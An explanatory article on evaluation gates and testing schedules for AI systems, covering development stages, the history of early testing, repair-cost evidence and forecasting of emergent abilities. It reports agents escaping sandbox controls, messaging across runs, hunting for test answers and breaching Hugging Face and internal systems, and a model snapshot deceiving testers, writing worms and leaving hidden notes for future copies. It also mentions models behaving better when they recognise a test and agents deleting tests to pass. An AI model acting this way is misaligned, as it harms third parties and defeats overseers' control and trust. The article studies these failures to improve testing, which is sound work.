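# Evaluating AI systems early and repeatedly: evaluation gates and assessment schedules

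## What an evaluation gate is and where it sits in development

AI developers test their systems to learn what the systems can do, how they tend to behave, and whether their safeguards work. Until a few years ago, they did most of this testing shortly before release. Developers of the most capable models now start testing at the planning stage, test again as the model changes, and set evaluation gates, which are steps in development that are conditional on the test results.

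OpenAI has an evaluation gate between research and staff use. During research, a new model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI described the arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, and the details here come from a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before the model leaves the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its monitorability (how easily an observer could catch it misbehaving, for instance because it writes its intentions into its reasoning). Some tests check for a specific failure, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay recorded sessions from Codex, the company's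 coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves in them. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattack and bioweapon requests that the public version will have. A safety review then covers the model and its safeguards together, and staff get the model only if it passes.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. An *evaluation gate* is a point at which work may not proceed until someone has reviewed specified evidence and made a decision. A team can run hundreds of evaluations without having a gate if it never pauses work to wait for the results.

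A *trigger point* is a condition that obliges the team to test again. The term appears in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose examples include elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access and "affordances", roughly the things a model can reach and act on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reproduces the wording. *Cadence* is how often evaluations recur, whether set by the calendar or by trigger points. If OpenAI added a new tool to its staff's model, that would be a trigger point, but it might require only a quick automated test while work continued.

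### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability test measures what a system can do when evaluators try hard to draw out an ability, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software. This effort is called *elicitation*, and it includes prompts, tools and further training. Elicitation matters because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Developers therefore run some capability tests on a variant with less safety training. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes one such test, a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than the older Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

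Tendency tests measure what a system does unprompted, such as whether a coding agent told to make a failing program pass its tests repairs the program or deletes the tests. These tests are harder to get right. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a model saying it has no objection to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do given a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Evaluators therefore have to look across many settings. According to its *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI combines fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's alignment.

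The third kind of test covers safeguards, such as filters, access limits and monitors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why developers test these separately. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. Findings about what the underlying model can do therefore apply to both, but findings about how well Fable's filters resist attack don't carry over to Mythos.

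These results also go stale at different times. Changing a filter leaves a capability finding intact, whereas a new tool can upset all three.

### The life of a large model

At the planning stage there is no model to test, so the evidence comes from weaker ones. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers evaluate their earlier models and small experimental ones, then forecast how the planned model would score. A worrying forecast might lead developers to change the data or the training tasks, or to train a smaller model than they had intended. However, some abilities appear only at larger scale, so testing small models gives no warning of them.

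Pre-training comes next. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and code, and its weights, the numbers that determine its output, change throughout. Engineers therefore test *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at one moment of training. Meta's policy calls for a set of evaluations on a first checkpoint, and for more if the model does well enough. Microsoft's policy calls for a light assessment during pre-training, another when it ends and another before deployment. Each result covers only what the model has learned by that checkpoint. Developers learn little from tendency tests this early, because a model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not yet act as an assistant.

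Up to the point of release, an evaluation result is still tied to a particular version of the model. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but the observations date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early". By the time the summary was published, METR had finished a fuller assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and it refers readers to that assessment for the broader picture.

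Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on judgments of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Post-training changes how the model behaves and how well it handles long tasks with tools. A tendency test run before this stage is therefore nearly useless afterward, and a capability test run before it probably underestimates what the model can now do. Conversely, Shevlane and colleagues warned that tests on the finished product may reveal little about the base model, especially after safety training.

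During reinforcement learning, a model also performs tasks before anyone has approved it for use. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls at this stage. The models have not yet had the safety training and review required for release. Researchers sometimes run much larger set-ups than the public can use, in one case 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. Training also produces huge numbers of actions that people do not check individually. These reasons support placing gates within training itself, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

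*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before the public sees it. The weights may not change at this step, but the model's surroundings do. A sandbox, for example, may contain no confidential Slack channel for the model to leak. Anthropic added a gate here for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before staff could use it more widely as an agent. *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on that model's system card, adds that the testers came from several teams, including alignment and interpretability. A day is enough for automated tests and some determined probing, but probably too short to catch a failure that shows up once in weeks of use. Testing before internal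 deployment still makes sense because, according to a remark by Anthropic that IST relays, nearly all the severe incidents involving Mythos Preview occurred on earlier internal versions, which a test at release would never have examined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 has a section on the review, which suggests that it has become routine.

At release, the number and variety of users increase sharply, and some of them want to do harm. Staff using a model for their jobs have little reason to attack its filters, so a lack of incidents during internal use is weak evidence that the filters work. Safeguard tests therefore matter more from this point on. OpenAI runs automated attacks against its most advanced models before release and brings in outside testers for the most capable. It also reviews monitoring alerts from staff use for changes in the underlying model's behavior.

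A developer may later update a model by training it further, connecting it to new tools, or letting customers fine-tune it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested measuring the size of a change by the extra training as a share of the original, or by the gain on standard benchmarks, and repeating the whole process for large changes. OpenAI's policy, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, also counts changes in how people access the model, such as releasing the weights, even when the model itself is the same.

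A model can also become more capable without being changed, because people find better ways to use it. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. For this reason, some company policies set retest intervals in calendar time as well as in computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, takes another approach. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records as trigger points the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them would no longer hold.

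### The life of a product built on someone else's model

Most teams pay a developer for access to a model and build around it instead of training their own. A retailer, for example, might want an assistant to answer customers' questions about returns and, eventually, to issue refunds.

During design, the team decides what the assistant may do and which failures would stop the launch. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) proposes starting with the decision the test will inform, then working out who could cause what harm, which capability that harm requires, and finally the threshold at which the capability counts as dangerous. Its example is whether to deploy a system that might help programmers with no security training attack critical infrastructure, but the same order works for a retailer's refund assistant. There, the decision is whether the assistant may pay refunds on its own, and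 the harm is a customer talking it into a refund they are not owed. The developer's system card helps the team choose a model, but it doesn't cover the retailer's returns policy.

A prototype adds written instructions and a few sample conversations. The system's behavior then depends on the instructions as much as on the model. Rewriting a paragraph about late returns can change answers about damaged goods, so results from before the rewrite need to be checked again.

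Integration connects the assistant to the order database, the policy documents and the refund tool, so mistakes that previously produced only wrong sentences can now produce wrong payments. The assistant also starts to read text written by outsiders, some of which may contain instructions planted to hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. Tests using clean sample conversations did not cover this attack. It therefore makes sense to test the whole system as well as the model alone.

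The pilot brings real customers, who write half-sentences, switch languages and ask about things no one on the team thought of. If an employee approves every refund during the pilot, the pilot tests the assistant only with that check in place. Launch may remove the check and will certainly raise the volume. If the assistant goes badly wrong in one conversation in a thousand, a pilot of 500 conversations has about a 61 percent chance of never showing the fault (0.999^500). At 10,000 conversations a day, the fault would occur about ten times a day.

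Maintenance continues for as long as the system is in use, because prices and policies change, customers learn what works on the assistant, and the developer retires the underlying model. Teams call a gradual change in a live system's performance *drift*, and a loss of quality or safety in a new version a *regression*. Newer models can also have regressions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled those about tracking and surveillance worse. A team that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 gets both changes, and can learn only from its own tests whether either matters to its customers.

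### Where the idea came from

The word "gate" comes from product development. In the 1980s Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor who studied why new products succeed or fail, set out what he called the stage-gate process. Work runs in stages, each more expensive than the last. Between stages, managers compare what the team has delivered with criteria set beforehand, then let the project continue, stop it, put it on hold or send it back. Cooper's gates protect a budget, but an AI model, unlike most products, may also cause harm before it is finished.

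The habit of testing at every change comes from software engineering. Under continuous integration, which spread from the late 1990s, programmers merge their work into a shared codebase at least daily, and each merge triggers automated tests. The practice also works well for AI products, though testing is more complicated because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Clinical trials give a new drug to more people as evidence about it builds up. The drug goes first to a small group, mainly to check safety and dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, then to larger trials, and monitoring continues after approval. Shevlane and colleagues proposed much the same for AI, with a developer widening access as evidence of safety builds up. The analogy is imperfect because a model may change several times between tests, while the drug in the last trial is normally the same compound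 as in the first.

Their paper appeared in May 2023, with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. For frontier AI, it combined a risk assessment before training, evaluations at regular intervals during training, another assessment before deployment, and further tests afterwards. It also advised developers to have other projects ready to use the computers if a training run stops, and to avoid firm promises of release dates. Parts of it are now dated. It gives internal deployment a single sentence and describes outside auditing as underdeveloped. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that risk assessments should determine whether and how a model is released, and that developers should repeat them when significant new information arrives. UK government guidance from the same year asked companies to set thresholds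 in advance and be ready to pause.

Companies began publishing policies along these lines in September 2023. The textbook chapter *Evaluation Frameworks* calls the approach "evaluation gated scaling", in which a company must pass set evaluations before it trains a larger model. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, by METR's count. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has both. OpenAI cannot deploy a model at the "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at "Critical" needs safeguards during development. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed at Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each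 step.

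## Why testing starts before a system is finished

Testing an unfinished model takes staff and computing power away from building it, and the results may describe a version that nobody will use. Supporters of early testing give four main reasons: faults found late cost more to fix, a model can do harm before release, early results leave time to change the design, and a team that has spent heavily and announced a release date finds it hard to stop. The evidence that models can do harm before release is now strong. The cost argument is probably the most familiar, but it is weaker than most people think.

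### The cost of a late fault

The claim that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found comes from software engineering, and above all from the American engineer Barry Boehm. His *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) drew on large projects of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In Boehm's figures, a mistake in the requirements, the document that states what the software must do, costs 1 unit to fix while the team is still writing them, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. For large projects, the increase could reach 100-fold even before delivery. The cost grows because one wrong sentence in the requirements can lead programmers to write hundreds of lines of wrong code, and other people then write tests and manuals to match.

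In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no general tendency for defects to take longer to fix the later they were removed. Developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. A typical requirements mistake took 13 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing. A typical coding mistake took 10 minutes in code review and 16 in acceptance testing with users. Nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The one exception was planning mistakes, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as when reviewers caught them early.

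The older evidence is also weak. One table that Menzies and colleagues examined cites nine sources for the rising cost of fixing defects later, but only Boehm's figures rest on real project data, and several of the others come from made-up examples. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported late-to-early cost ratios above 100 to 1 for large projects but did not publish their data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, by contrast, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

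These results don't show that delay is harmless. The 171 projects were mostly small, with a median team of six and a median length of two months, so mistakes had little time to spread. All the teams used the same development process, which emphasizes early reviews. The data stop at delivery and don't separate serious defects from trivial ones. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools have made old code easier to revise, but that the effect may persist in very large or complex systems.

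For a team building on someone else's model, many faults are as easy to fix as the ones in that study. If the retailer's refund assistant misstates the returns policy, someone can rewrite the instructions in ten minutes, before or after launch, though rerunning the tests may well take longer.

Engineers can't correct a fault in the model itself by editing a line, as they could in ordinary code. They can train the model further, which may remove the fault, or return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training since then. Suppose a reinforcement learning run lasts 60 days, and on day 10 someone adds a task that accidentally rewards cheating. If a test reveals the problem on day 15, the team can return to the day-10 checkpoint and repeat five days of training. If nobody notices until day 60, the same repair means repeating 50 days. When some further training fixes the problem, even a late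 repair may need little computing.

So the argument still applies to AI, but only to faults that can't be removed without retraining. Nobody seems to have published data on AI models comparable to the data on the 171 projects, and Boehm's multipliers shouldn't be used as a substitute.

### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company that made it, and describes three ways this could happen. Testing at release suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the people who use them. METR's argument is a reason to test AI models earlier, regardless of repair costs.

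One is that criminals or a foreign government could steal the weights and use the model without any of the developer's safeguards. By testing the model, the developer can learn how dangerous the weights would be if stolen, and therefore how well to guard them. The developer needs to know this before the weights exist, or very soon after, which is partly why METR also asked companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do.

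METR added in a footnote that training is much less reversible than deployment. A company can end the risk from using a model by withdrawing it from public service or telling staff to stop using it. When a company stops a training run, the weights produced so far still exist, and someone could steal them. Deleting the weights would remove that risk, but few companies would want to delete something so expensive. The comparison holds only for models that the developer keeps on its own computers, because a company can't recall weights once it has published them for anyone to download.

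Another danger is that an employee could use a model to do serious harm, since employees may have access to a more capable model than the public does, with fewer restrictions. Here too, a capability test shows how serious the harm could be, though access controls and logs probably do more to prevent it.

METR was also concerned that a model might act against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere. It noted that this could happen even during training. METR still considered release tests necessary and agreed that they prevent many harms from outside users, but it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

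In July 2026, something close to the third scenario METR had described in January 2025 happened at OpenAI. The company gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models, mainly a research model that it calls Internal Model 1 and did not intend to release. One of the evaluations, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on Internal Model 1 got around the controls meant to keep them offline, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers.

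The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

The behavior had started in training about two months earlier. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note for other agents, asking for a missing file. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired it without realizing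 what the messages meant, and the evaluations resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on July 19.

A test at release would have missed this because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also concludes that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. Apollo, which tests models for deception and related behavior, has an interest in that conclusion because it wants to place its own evaluators inside AI companies, but the facts support the conclusion. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had already made the general point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

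Even if OpenAI had run a release test on the model, the result might have been reassuring. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the company added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Developers normally run release tests on that public configuration. The research configuration had fewer safeguards because the evaluation was meant to find out what the models could do.

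The case also complicates the argument for early testing, because the harm happened during an early test. A test of hacking ability gives a model tools, a difficult goal and reasons to look for weaknesses. ExploitGym added to the risk by including tasks that may have no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Running such a test earlier without secure containment and live monitoring would bring the same danger sooner.

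Acting on signs that were already there would have helped. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a run that contributed to the model. Training had then reinforced the behavior. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

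Other cases in 2026 involved less damage. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to a limited group of staff. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. OpenAI now keeps a public list of incidents, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with entries for July, August and September. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe so far.

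### The pauses, and what they cost

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following months. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tested smaller ones. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

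The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It published its proposal on safety documentation on September 28 and had resumed training by late October. The measures OpenAI took after July had not prevented another unreleased model from getting online, although this time the company responded by stopping the work.

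According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require such a pause. This is hard to reconcile with its disclosure that its models had hacked real systems during testing, unless those cases were much milder or had other causes.

Early testing and monitoring are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Some tests also need scarce materials. One outside tester told Axios that his team would have to buy information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to check responsibly whether a model can exploit them. A company can't repeat such a test every few days. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests concentrating tests on moments when risk is likely to have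 risen, such as when a model beats the previous best results on general benchmarks.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 sessions, five of them dangerous, and flags all five but also flags 1 percent of the rest by mistake. Staff then receive about 105 alerts, of which about 100 are false. After a few weeks, people start to assume that the next alert is false too. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed the June alert for this reason, but it is an easy mistake to make when most alerts don't matter.

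Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI has since changed its default, so the responsible teams must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This makes alerts harder to dismiss, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one can now stop a training run. The monitors are also limited because they rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found doesn't always reflect what is driving the model.

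### Time to change the design

Developers can still change a model in response to early tests, while tests just before release mostly help them decide whether to launch it. The best-documented example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early snapshot of the model, taken partway through post-training. Apollo tested whether it would scheme, meaning pursue a goal by deceiving its users or developers. In most scenarios, Apollo gave the model a strong goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and then put an obstacle in its way. The snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left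 hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot to the public or to its own staff.

In its own tests, Anthropic had also found that early versions of the model were far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, including instructions to help plan violent attacks. It discovered that it had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to prevent this. Anthropic restored the dataset, made further changes, and reported that the problem was largely fixed in the released model. It believed this excessive obedience explained most, but not all, of what Apollo had seen, because Apollo's scenarios relied heavily on system prompts.

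Apollo Research accepts that developers have much more context for investigating their own training runs than outsiders can build up. An outside tester could show that the snapshot was deceptive, but finding the missing dataset required access to the training records. Anthropic had time to investigate because the tests came while post-training was still under way. If the same results had arrived two days before launch, the company would have had to delay, or release the model with a warning and a filter.

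Apollo's early test was worthwhile because the problem it found was real and Anthropic fixed it. But the snapshot Apollo tested lacked part of its safety training, so its bad behavior is hardly surprising, and the results are little evidence about the version that customers received. Anthropic did not have Apollo repeat its tests on the final model, so the claim that the deception had mostly gone rests on Anthropic's own assessment and its explanation of the cause.

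Testing an unfinished model may sometimes reveal more than testing a finished one. Advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and a model that does may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research lists this as one of the limits of testing only the last checkpoint. An earlier checkpoint might show a tendency that later training teaches the model to hide, though clean results on both checkpoints wouldn't prove that the tendency is absent.

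More recently, OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability, while much of the work on it was still to come. OpenAI moved that work into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research, and required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. The early result changed the conditions of development more than it changed the model. If OpenAI had waited for a release test, it would have done all that work under weaker controls before learning that it needed stronger ones.

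The same thing happens on a smaller scale with an ordinary product. If the retailer finds in the prototype that customers can talk the assistant into giving refunds, it can have the assistant prepare refunds for an employee to approve. That design is much harder to adopt after launch, when the company has already reassigned the employees who used to approve refunds.

### Money spent and dates announced

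People tend to continue with a project because they have already put money into it, even when they can't get that money back. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival brings out a better plane. 85 percent of people said they would spend the last million to finish. In another group, who were told of no earlier investment, 17 percent said they would spend a million on the same inferior plane.

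Even a rational team can end up finishing a faulty model. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and will earn $150 million if it is sound, but only $80 million if it has a certain fault. A team that foresees the fault before training will change the design, because the faulty model would lose $20 million. If the team instead finds the fault after spending $95 million, finishing costs another $5 million and brings in $80 million, a gain of $75 million. Starting again costs $100 million and brings in $150 million, a gain of only $50 million, so finishing the faulty model is the sensible commercial decision. This calculation leaves out any harm to people outside the company, which might be the main reason to care about the fault.

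Launch dates add to the pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum essay, draws a comparison with the Challenger space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings the night before. The essay adds that outside evaluators typically get days to examine a model. However, it is one writer's analogy and provides little evidence of how often launch dates have changed decisions.

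On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns among its own researchers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied with the balance between that persistence and the risk of unauthorized actions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was due to speak at the company's developer conference the next day, an obvious occasion to launch a model.

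A company can hold back a launch at the last moment. But OpenAI had paused its most advanced training only a week earlier, Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were about to meet the president in Washington while their companies faced pressure over safety. A risky launch that week might have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. In a quieter month, with no recent incident in the news, the company might have given the conference date more weight.

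## What can be measured at each stage of development

What developers can measure depends largely on how finished the model is. Before training, they have only the training data and forecasts based on other models. During pre-training they can measure how well the model predicts text, and by post-training they can watch it carry out tasks. They usually leave the slowest and most realistic tests, which need outside experts or volunteers, until the model is nearly finished.

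### Before training

A team can review the training data before any model exists. Reviewers look for benchmark questions, because a model that has memorized the answers will score too high. They can also remove material they don't want the model to learn, such as instructions for making weapons. Software does most of the searching, so the review costs little compared with training. But the review can't show what a model will work out by combining harmless facts.

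The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes how developers decide which training runs to watch closely. Some assess a model in detail only if its training compute reaches a set level, but make exceptions for specialized models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. If developers expect a large jump in ability, they may work out in advance who could misuse the model and how, then monitor the run more closely.

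Developers can estimate the size of the jump by training several small models and extending the trend. This works well for the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves in which loss falls steadily across more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

However, developers mostly want to know what a model will be able to do, and loss predicts that poorly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier project's results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or had too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

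Small changes in the set-up also affected the trends. On a test of common sense, performance improved steadily in one project's results but rose and fell in another's, although both had trained models on some of the same data. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39 percent figure comes from ordinary benchmarks in a single project, so it is weak evidence of how often forecasts of dangerous abilities would fail, but it does mean that a team should check that a trend exists for its own task before relying on it.

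### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Some sudden jumps follow from arithmetic. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps to break into a test network, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p*^20.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Average steps completed before the first mistake |
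|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 18.0 |

At 80 percent accuracy per step, a team that counts only complete successes has a 56 percent chance of seeing none in 50 attempts. If the team gives partial credit for each step completed, it sees the average double from four steps to eight by the time the success rate reaches 12 percent. An average of eight steps would be a useful early warning if the team plans to add safeguards before the agent can succeed half the time, which takes about 96.6 percent accuracy per step.

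Partial credit can also mislead. An agent that completes 19 of a task's 20 steps perfectly but can never do the last one gets 95 percent partial credit and always fails the task. Real agents also notice some of their mistakes and try again, so their success rate can be higher than the formula predicts. Partial credit is therefore more useful for deciding when to look more closely than for predicting when the agent will succeed.

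Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many jumps this kind of arithmetic explains. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and listed dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short sums and multiplications until they reached 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and then improved sharply. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with much the same design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

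Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. They scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when every digit had to be right, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted how many corrections each answer needed. When they asked the small models many more questions, those models sometimes got the whole answer right. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

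Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still flat, as the scoring argument would suggest, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Some jumps also have a cause inside the model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can't solve at all without a minimum number of layers.

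*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that some jumps are real. The researchers trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do it and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. Larger models were more likely to fall into the successful group. A developer who trains only one model of each size will see a jump whenever the next model happens to land in the successful group.

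*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when an ability appears during training depends partly on chance. An ability could therefore be missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, with little warning in the overall loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the published examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also finds that continuous scoring removes some jumps and leaves others. But all-or-nothing scoring is often right for judging risk, because an attacker needs a program that works. If steady improvement at each step of a task raises the success rate from 1 percent to 82 percent, the danger has risen quickly even though nothing sudden happened inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that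 researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

### Forecasts from other companies' models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids the expense of training a series of models by building forecasts from existing ones. It uses standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models trained in the same way at different sizes. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single combined score captured nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and three captured about 97 percent.

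The forecast has two parts. Within a model family, the combined scores *S* rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute *C*, so *S* ≈ θ log *C* + ν. θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The error rate *E* on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve that is the same for every family, logit(*E*) ≈ β·*S* + α, where logit(*E*) means log(*E*/(1 − *E*)).

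Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent using only results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), forecasts of this kind are more accurate than those based on compute or model size alone. A team may need to test only 10 to 20 existing models to make one.

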